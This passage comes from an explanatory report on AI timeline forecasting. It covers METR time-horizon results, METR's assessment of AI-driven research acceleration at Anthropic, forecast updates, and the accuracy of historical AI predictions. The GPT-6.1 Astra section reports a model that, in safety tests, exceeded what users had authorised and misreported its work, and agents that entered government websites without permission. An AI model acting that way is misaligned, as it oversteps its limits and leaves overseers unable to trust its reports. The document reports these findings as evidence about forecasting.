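| Constant at 6 months | 4 months | 7.5 | 30 months | 6 months late |
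| Grew from 2 to 6 months | 6 months | 7.5 | 45 months | 21 months late |
| Shrank from 6 to 2 months | 3 months | 6.5 | 19.5 months | 4.5 months early |

When public progress appears to slow, research may have slowed, or companies may be testing their models for longer before release. To tell which, an outsider would need to know when the companies finished each model.

Testing by third parties adds a second delay. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public and METR has an estimate it trusts. Running the tests typically takes at least one or two weeks, and METR warns that the gap before publication can be "significant". It also does not test every model. When METR updated the page in May 2026, it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and it cautions readers that the list is not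 a complete record of the most capable models.

### Claude Mythos Preview

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and METR published its result on 8 May, five to ten weeks after the test.

The LEAP panel began one of its surveys during that gap. On 20 April the Forecasting Research Institute told panellists that the longest 80% time horizon so far was 1.5 hours, and asked how long it would be by the end of 2026. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. METR then estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. Panellists who answered in April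 were predicting slow growth to a level that a model had probably reached in March.

Outsiders could estimate Claude Mythos Preview's METR result without waiting for METR, because Anthropic published benchmark scores when it announced the model. On the same day, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) compared the general capability scores of 14 earlier reasoning models with their METR results and used the relationship to estimate the new model's result. A commenter in the forum discussion *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* tried the same with a single programming benchmark.

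| Source | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue, 7 April | 16 hours | not given |
| Forum commenter, early April | 34.4 hours | 11 hours |
| METR, 8 May | at least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55) | 3.1 hours |

Donahue's estimate looks excellent, but METR's interval is so wide that it also includes the commenter's 34.4 hours. The 80% figures are a better test, and the commenter's was more than three times too high. The commenter had foreseen the problem. Nobody knew the highest score a perfect model could get on that benchmark, so near the top a small gain in score could imply almost any time horizon.

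The result was harder to explain than to estimate. Outsiders did not even agree that there had been a jump. According to Wiblin, the model seemed to bring six months of progress in three on Anthropic's own capability index, the AECI. Todd reports that outside estimates on Epoch AI's public index put it on the existing trend. Anthropic calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of either 1.9 or 4.3, depending on which earlier model it took as the start of the new trend.

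Wiblin favoured size as the explanation for Mythos's gains. The model was rumoured to be about five times as large as Anthropic's previous top models, and larger models generally perform better. Greenblatt guessed its training compute from Anthropic's overall supply of chips, and his figure was close to the industry's long-run trend, which gives the size explanation little support. Anthropic credited human research for the gains it could identify, but said the details were too sensitive to publish. A company can train a larger model and improve its methods at the same time, so all three accounts may be partly right.

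The explanation for the jump makes a large difference to a forecast. If a milestone was 24 months away at the old pace and the company then makes six months' progress in three months, 18 months' worth of work remains. If the jump came from a single increase in size, the old pace returns and the milestone arrives 21 months after the start. If it came from methods that permanently double the pace, the remaining work takes nine months and the milestone arrives after 12.

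Anthropic announced the successor to Mythos Preview about two months later, and progress on the company's index seemed to have returned to its old rate, which gave some support to the first reading. Wiblin concluded in July that Mythos had probably not started a permanently faster trend, but expected a similar jump each time a company trains a new largest model. Wiblin also warned that two models released two months apart could not settle the question. An outsider could hardly have done better at the time. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR had access to Anthropic's training-compute figures before it ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration it reported in November.

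### GPT-6.1 Astra and hidden trouble

Outsiders can be unaware of a company's problems as well as its advances, though people who worry about hidden information usually think of the advances. OpenAI planned to put a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. The model could do more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Until late September, an outsider following OpenAI's releases had good reason to expect the next one to continue the trend.

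On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding the model back because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reports that the model had done worse than the previous one on tests of whether it stayed within what users had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused the training of its most advanced models the week before the announcement, after disclosing that some AI agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by entering government websites without permission.

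The effect on a timeline depends on the milestone. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, so a forecaster who asks when a capability will first exist should probably move their estimate slightly earlier. LEAP's definition of AGI requires the system to be on sale, so a model that OpenAI won't release does not count. An Automated Coder does not have to be released, but few managers would give up their human engineers for one that ignores limits and misreports its work. A pause in training also slows growth, whatever the milestone.

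The trouble was brief. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) covers a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. A forecaster who took the missing October release as a sign that AI had stalled would have been wrong within two months. The tests also did not show that OpenAI had run out of ways to make models more capable. The episode is better evidence that capability and readiness for release can change independently, and that outsiders cannot tell from release dates alone which of them has changed.

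The Wall Street Journal first reported this problem, and OpenAI later confirmed it publicly. When a training run produces a disappointing model, the company can abandon it and release the next one, so the failure may never become news. Outsiders are therefore likely to hear about more of the successes than the failures, which offsets some of the bias from unreleased models.

### How far public evidence still constrains a forecast

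The best argument for trusting timelines inferred from public evidence is that companies can't keep a lead secret for long. A company that holds back a better model gives its rivals time to win customers. Anthropic announced a successor to Mythos Preview for release about two months after the preview, or around three months after METR's test. At one doubling every four months, a three-month lag leads outsiders to underestimate capability by a factor of about 1.7. Correcting for the lag brings a forecast date forward by three months, which is small compared with the gap of more than two years between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder.

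Chips and spending are also hard to hide. Wiblin estimated that the large technology companies would invest about $600 billion in AI in 2026, and that the world's supply of AI computing power was tripling each year. The machines that print the most advanced chips are so complex that their number grows by only about 20% a year. Outsiders can use these figures to put an upper limit on how much any company could have scaled up in secret. Sarma and colleagues, who are sceptical of most forecasting methods, accept that trends in computing power and investment have real predictive value. But the totals don't show how a company divides its chips between training, experiments and serving customers, which greatly affects the pace of research.

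Outsiders also learn from what employees say. The rumour about the size of Mythos gave them a number that Anthropic had not published and that they could not check. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for an international effort to manage the speed of AI development. This suggests that many insiders take rapid progress seriously, but it does not show how rapid they expect it to be.

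Full disclosure might also settle less than outsiders imagine, and some of the disagreement between forecasts would remain. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it.

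These arguments are persuasive about the present level of AI. An outsider can observe typical lags, allow for them and widen the range of dates to cover unusually long or short ones. Secrecy alone is no reason to keep moving the median earlier, because companies also keep failures secret.

The defence is much weaker for a recent change in the growth rate. If research inside a company speeds up today, outsiders see nothing until the next models come out, and they then need several releases to tell a new trend from a single good model. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models were also becoming harder to measure, which lengthens the wait. A given lag also hides more as progress accelerates. A six-month lag hides a 2.8-fold increase in capability if capability doubles every four months, and an eightfold increase if it doubles every two.

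## What changed when an outside evaluator was let in?

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR investigate whether the company's research had recently sped up, the kind of change that outsiders see last. In its assessment, published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration. Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) into 2027.

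### What METR could see

METR gave the project the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz quotes a longer list from METR that also includes measures of pre-training and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company, and its forecasts of how a future model would score.

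METR did not try out the unreleased models. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked to do so nor received permission, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, although METR got more access overall than it expected. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's records and staff accounts. It could judge whether Anthropic was interpreting its own data correctly, but was less likely to notice if the data were wrong.

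METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR controlled the methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. The agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether a finding depended on it. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had the greatest influence on METR's conclusions.

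### How fast is "twice as fast"?

METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence METR could publish was Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. AECI scores had risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate. The table gives METR's figures, as Bot Mutiny reports them.

| Basis of the estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
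|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval is narrower than METR's real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it allows for error in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. The higher an index places its hardest tasks on its difficulty scale, the more a model appears to improve when it solves a few more of them. Depending on this assumption, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

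METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration and favour the lower figure. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A scale built partly on the rivals' scores would then be a poor measure of Anthropic's progress, which would favour the higher figure.

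The comparison period also matters. Brinsa notes that Anthropic progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster. METR settled on a figure of about 2 partly because of other evidence that it could not publish. Most but not all of the team agreed with that judgement.

AP (2026) summed up the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim was narrower. It covered well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result, and METR was unsure how far the gains extended to other work. Anthropic's models were also nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, so the index was becoming less reliable.

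### What the unreleased models added

Wiblin's view that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump had been consistent with the public scores alone. Mowshowitz was always sceptical of this view but accepts that the public data could support it.

A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration look alike at first. After a one-time jump, new models stay a fixed distance above the old trend line, but if the faster pace continues, that distance grows. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, dprkay (2026) gives the slope of METR's new trend as about 29 points a year, which implies an old slope of about 15, so the distance would grow by about 14 points a year. Telling the two apart requires models released well after the jump, and the public had few of those.

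METR could add models that Anthropic was already using internally. It dated each one from the day it became available to most employees, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Including these models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. It also raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with one of its smaller models.

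Those two figures are fairly close, so adding the unreleased models did more to rule out one explanation than to change the headline number. It did not rule out a mixture of a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with both, the data fitted quite well, and the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to affect research, gave a ratio of 1.69. Either would still be a large acceleration, though smaller than METR's.

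The unreleased models were also not far ahead on the index. Two of them shared dates with public models and scored only about 1.6 points higher, or three weeks of progress at the new rate. But the index may not capture the abilities that matter most for research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points out that one of these models, known only as Model 2, scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it the general skills that raise a score on the index. If companies increasingly build models for their own research, outsiders could know the release lag exactly and still underestimate the abilities that AGI timelines depend on.

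### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration, but it was less confident about what had caused it. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR called this a guess with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure.

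The interviews that METR could quote support both AI and non-AI explanations. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, and a third preferred an explanation that Anthropic had redacted except for the words "non-AI factor".

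METR also reported informal Slack polls in which the company's staff voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Staff seem to have exaggerated in earlier polls, and even if they did work 12 times faster, the models' progress would speed up by much less.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards in three steps from doubled progress to the speed-up of researchers that could produce it.

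Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each used to contribute half and only methods speed up, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty, including about AI's share of the acceleration.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, progress on methods speeds up by the square root of the researchers' speed-up. For methods to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, researchers must therefore work 4 to 9 times as fast (2² to 3²).

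Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more work. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10, though it could be substantially more or less.

This is close to the 12 from the emoji polls, but both numbers are too uncertain for the match to mean much. Under the rough rule that Kwa took from Greenblatt, progress doubles at an uplift of only about 3.5. Even that would have seemed remarkable a few months earlier. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called a true fourfold speed-up of everything employees do "very unlikely" and promised, in the rest of its title, to "radically shorten" timelines if the claim proved correct.

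AI was still helping researchers rather than replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it could soon do so.

### Anthropic's own threshold

METR published a second review on the same day, about Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had expressed less confidence in the private version of that report than in the public one that the speed-up was below 2. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

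A factor of 2 matters because it is close to the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company takes as its models improve. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold when overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its share offering documents in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

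By METR's figures, Anthropic is very near the policy's threshold but not clearly over it. The policy compares present progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, whereas METR's comparison period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. However, the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects, and Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

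In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's previous risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. By November, METR believed it had found AI doing roughly that.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecast

Lifland and colleagues began by separating AI's part of the acceleration from the rest, and estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives much the same answer. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change, measured in proportional terms, its part is

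2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

They then compared this with what they had expected. In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-caused speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. A speed-up of 1.7 was also about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

Next, they used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive, given the new evidence.

| Method | Forecast for a SAR |
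|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research work AI can automate | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift gained from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model of AI improving itself, by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought | Some time in 2027 |
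| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of the simple methods leave out further speed-up from automation, so the dates they give could be too late. But the mid-2028 date relies on staff reports that may be too generous. Davidson's model gives a date in 2027 only on the assumption that better software alone can keep AI progress accelerating.

The last method uses the full model, which has many uncertain inputs, such as how quickly research taste improves. The forecasters run it many times with different values to get a spread of dates. To take account of METR's report, they kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In the median remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, and a SAR arrived five months later. When they also required a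 speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later.

After weighing all this, every member of the team expected a SAR to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI development. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029. Lifland's forecast changed more. In August, his median for the Automated Coder, which has to come before a SAR, was January 2030, so his SAR forecast must have moved by at least two years in less than three months. The team lists other reasons for the change, but METR's report was the largest.

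Some change was clearly justified, since the model had treated the reported acceleration as very unlikely. The February 2027 date deserves less weight because it rests on the few runs in which the model produced fast enough progress, and a model that gives an observed event such a low probability may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for a fault in the model but reached no strong conclusion.

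The date also depends on the 1.7 figure, although METR's range was wide. By the same arithmetic, the AI-caused speed-up is about 1.2 if progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and about 2.4 if it is 3 times as fast. A speed-up of 1.2 is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, so anyone who believed that estimate would have little reason to change their forecast.

Other forecasters reached similar dates using different methods. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year, and called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Mowshowitz had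 already moved to early dates, so he made only minor changes. These forecasts do not independently confirm one another, because they all start from data about the same company.

### Sooner, or also faster afterwards?

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the report as strong evidence that AI may fully automate AI research sooner than readers thought. Davidson treats it as moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence.

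First, if METR is right, AI is already speeding up research more than Davidson had realised and is also improving faster, so full automation will arrive sooner than he had expected.

The second depends on whether AI can keep speeding up its own improvement without a faster increase in computing power. Davidson breaks the process into three links:

- **From better AI to more research labour.** Anthropic's research labour seems to have increased a great deal during about two years' worth of progress on the index. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before.
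- **From more labour to more research effort overall.** Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps without extra chips. It does not test the more moderate view that a shortage of chips will stop the acceleration at several times today's pace. Davidson's opinion of this link changed only slightly.
- **From more effort to better AI.** Some of the acceleration in late 2025 came from causes other than AI, which may mean that progress had become easier to make. Davidson thinks this link is a little stronger than before.

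The first and third links are alternative explanations of the same speed-up. If AI contributed little, then each unit of research effort now produces more progress, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew faster. Doubts about AI's contribution therefore weaken the case for an intelligence explosion less than they might seem to.

Davidson is still unsure whether there will be an intelligence explosion, and is less confident of one than Lifland and colleagues, who titled their update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They disagree mostly about what happens after full automation, so the disagreement gives little reason to reject Lifland and colleagues' dates for a SAR.

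### A speed-up that OpenAI had first?

The most interesting objection comes from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who points out in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best ECI scores across the industry had already started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models at that time, using reinforcement learning to train them to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's models accounted for most of the change, and Anthropic's showed no similar speed-up at the time.

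The slope of Anthropic's trend roughly doubled in late 2025. The change is visible in the ordinary ECI, without the company's internal index or unreleased models. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, so the industry is not moving at four times its original pace. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's earlier acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration could not have the same cause, a year later.

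METR agrees with part of this account, that non-AI factors were important in late 2025. The dispute is about why progress was still fast in October 2026. Cotra argues that ideas get harder to find, so sustaining a faster pace requires an ever larger contribution from AI. But OpenAI's faster trend stayed roughly straight after 2024, apparently without such help, so the persistence of a faster trend is weak evidence that AI is causing it. METR's reasons for crediting AI might answer this objection, but Anthropic redacted them.

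Future models could help settle the question. If Anthropic has simply adopted a better training method, its progress should stay at about twice the old rate, then slow as the gains from that method run out. If AI is driving the acceleration, the rate should keep rising. dprkay suspects that it was already rising in 2026, from about 1.5 times the old rate for much of the year to about twice the old rate more recently, but concedes that the error bars are wide enough for the pattern to be noise.

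Even if nostalgebraist is right, part of the AI Futures Project's update still holds. Its extrapolation of research taste assumes only that the recent pace continues, whatever the cause, and still gives a SAR in 2027. The objection weakens the February date more, because that date requires AI to be causing most of the acceleration already.

There are practical limits too. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning may already use so much of the training compute that companies cannot double its share again. AI assistance is also becoming expensive. According to OpenAI, its researchers at the 90th percentile of AI use were using about $7,500 worth a day by mid-August 2026, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, dprkay sees room for only a few more doublings.

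### What readers have to take on trust

The redacted material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of possible bottlenecks and the company's forecasts. Readers would need these to choose between METR's explanation and nostalgebraist's. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it would have liked.

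Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. A company could reasonably have this motive whether it wanted AI development to slow down or wanted to stay ahead. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it.

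Bot Mutiny lists some other reasons for caution, all of which METR disclosed. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period or before it, and had received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. This gives it some reason to soften its criticism, though it did publish that most of its best evidence was missing.

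The assessment covers only Anthropic. This is a bigger limitation for forecasts about the whole industry than for forecasts of a milestone such as a SAR, which the fastest company can reach alone, but outsiders do not know whether Anthropic is the fastest. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks inside OpenAI in 2026, but they were testing how well the company monitored its AI agents, and their findings include no estimate of how fast its research was moving. Mowshowitz would like the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the unredacted report.

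## How accurate were AI forecasts made before 2022?

The dates in the forecasts that followed METR's report have not arrived yet. Older forecasts are easier to judge, because people have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s and many of their dates have passed.

### The famous misses

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue, dates the forecast to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who consulted the original texts of many early forecasts for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980.

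Muehlhauser also thinks people exaggerate what Simon meant. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, face-to-face service or some kinds of unfamiliar problem, because machines would have the smallest advantage there. His forecast therefore falls short of HLMI, which requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people. But Simon's claim that machines would be technically able to do all human work by 1980 was wrong.

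The best-known forecast attributed to Marvin Minsky, another founder, may not be his. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and later called the quotation made up. The reporter, Brad Darrach, also misspelled the name of the robot he was describing, greatly exaggerated its abilities and called Alan Turing "Ronald". A safer example of Minsky's optimism is from 1967, when he said that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

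The roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers to have humanlike abilities by around 2010, according to the Archive's entry for 1988. Muehlhauser explains that Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the human brain's. In the Archive's judgement, computing power grew as Moravec expected, but computers did not gain the humanlike abilities he predicted.

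Some early forecasters moved their dates. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, until about 1979. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years.

These men were more optimistic than many of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The first two periods have passed without such computers, so only the most popular answer could still be right. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* concludes from this survey that researchers did not just predict "twenty years" every year.

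Muehlhauser tried to work out what he would have believed at the time. He thinks he might have shared the optimism after fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent with people like Simon and Minsky. After more than 40 hours, he would probably have sided with sceptics such as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off. Muehlhauser admits that hindsight makes this hard to judge.

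### A database of 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first large study of AI forecasts. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risk, had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline. Armstrong converted each of the 95 to a single date for human-level AI. He used the midpoint if the author gave a range, the year by which the author thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving if there was one, and the median response if the source was a survey. If a prediction was only about a weaker or a superhuman AI, he used its date unchanged. The database therefore mixes different milestones, and it counts a survey of dozens of people the same as one person's guess.

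Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage. They had expected this, because experts do best when they get quick feedback, and people who forecast human-level AI get almost none. They also found little support for the idea that forecasters place AI just before their own deaths. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

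The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the public spreadsheet has no column recording whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority rather than on something like a model or an argument. Good and Moravec were each counted as both expert and non-expert, and Darrach, the *Life* reporter, was counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's background.

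| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, though each is small. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so this difference does not show that AGI researchers know more.

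The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser looked at 65 forecasts by individuals in a version of the same collection. About 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. Only three were made between 1971 and 1992. People who expect AI in 20 years are probably more likely to publish a date than people who expect it in 200, which may explain part of the cluster.

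### Can AI always be twenty years away?

People often cite the cluster as proof that AI forecasts are worthless, but a constant distance can be correct. Suppose human-level AI depends on a discovery that has a 3.4% chance of happening each year, however long people have already waited. The chance that it has not happened after 20 years is

0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.50.

The median wait is therefore 20 years, and it stays at 20 years for as long as the discovery hasn't happened. A forecaster who understood this would have given a median date of 1980 in 1960, 2000 in 1980 and 2020 in 2000. There was a one-in-eight chance that all three dates would pass without AI, which would be unlucky but not absurd.

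Real forecasters should do better than this, because they can see AI improving and the cost of computing falling. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* treats the similarity between old and new predictions as weak evidence that forecasters were not responding much to events. It also notes that when forecasts differ by a century, many must be wrong, but the set may still be informative. Armstrong and Sotala's data are good evidence against trusting any one person's date, but much weaker evidence that nobody could have made a useful forecast.

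### The 2016 survey's milestones

More forecasts of narrower milestones can be checked. The 352 researchers who answered the first AI Impacts survey in 2016 also predicted when AI would reach 32 such milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Seven years later, Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared their median dates with what had happened and at first judged them "just right". Six dates were too early and six too late, and only one outcome, AI's failure to beat the best human players of Angry Birds, fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

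He changed his mind after the 2022 round, in which AI Impacts asked the same questions of a mostly new group of researchers. This time nine milestones arrived earlier than predicted, and none arrived on time or late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. AI had already achieved some of them before the survey, including beating top poker players in 2019, which the median respondent expected in 2027. Questions about past events may have confused respondents. But ChatGPT reached five of the milestones about three months after the survey closed, and respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

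Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task. Someone who thinks a problem is hard but solvable might answer "six years" in either 2016 or 2022. If AI then solves the problem in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, although both came from the same reasoning. The change between rounds partly supports this. Over those six years, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to the same date, and would have moved six years if they had kept to the same number of years away. But the researchers also brought a few of the hardest milestones forward by 14 to 29 years, so they were not simply repeating themselves.

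The 2016 forecasts also scored well partly because of when they were graded. By Alexander's list, 15 of the 32 milestones had neither happened nor come due, so nobody could yet count them as errors. One was proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, which the 2016 group expected in 2066 and the 2022 group in 2037. OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, forty years before the 2016 group's date. This is only one example, but the 2016 forecast was far too late, and proving such theorems is closer to AGI than answering quiz questions or playing poker.

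### From the brain to a date: biological anchors

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to replace such impressions with a calculation. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) presented a model, soon called Bio Anchors, that forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Transformative AI meant AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra warned that many inputs were still uncertain and asked readers not to share the report's main graphs widely.

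The model compares the computing power needed to train such an AI with the amount that developers will be able to afford. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* walks through the central estimate of the amount needed. Suppose an AI as capable as the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second. If each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) accounts for about 10 of those, the AI has 10¹⁵ parameters, or 10,000 times as many as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Trends from earlier AI systems then give

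training compute = H × 10³⁰ operations,

where H is the horizon in seconds, the time it takes to find out whether an action worked. For a slot machine that is about a second, and for starting a company it may be ten years. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations. A one-second horizon therefore requires ten million times as much, and a horizon of just over a day (10⁵ seconds) requires a trillion times as much.

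Nobody knew the right horizon, so Cotra used several. She added other anchors, including one for all the computation animal brains did during evolution. According to Epoch AI, she divided 90% of the weight among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

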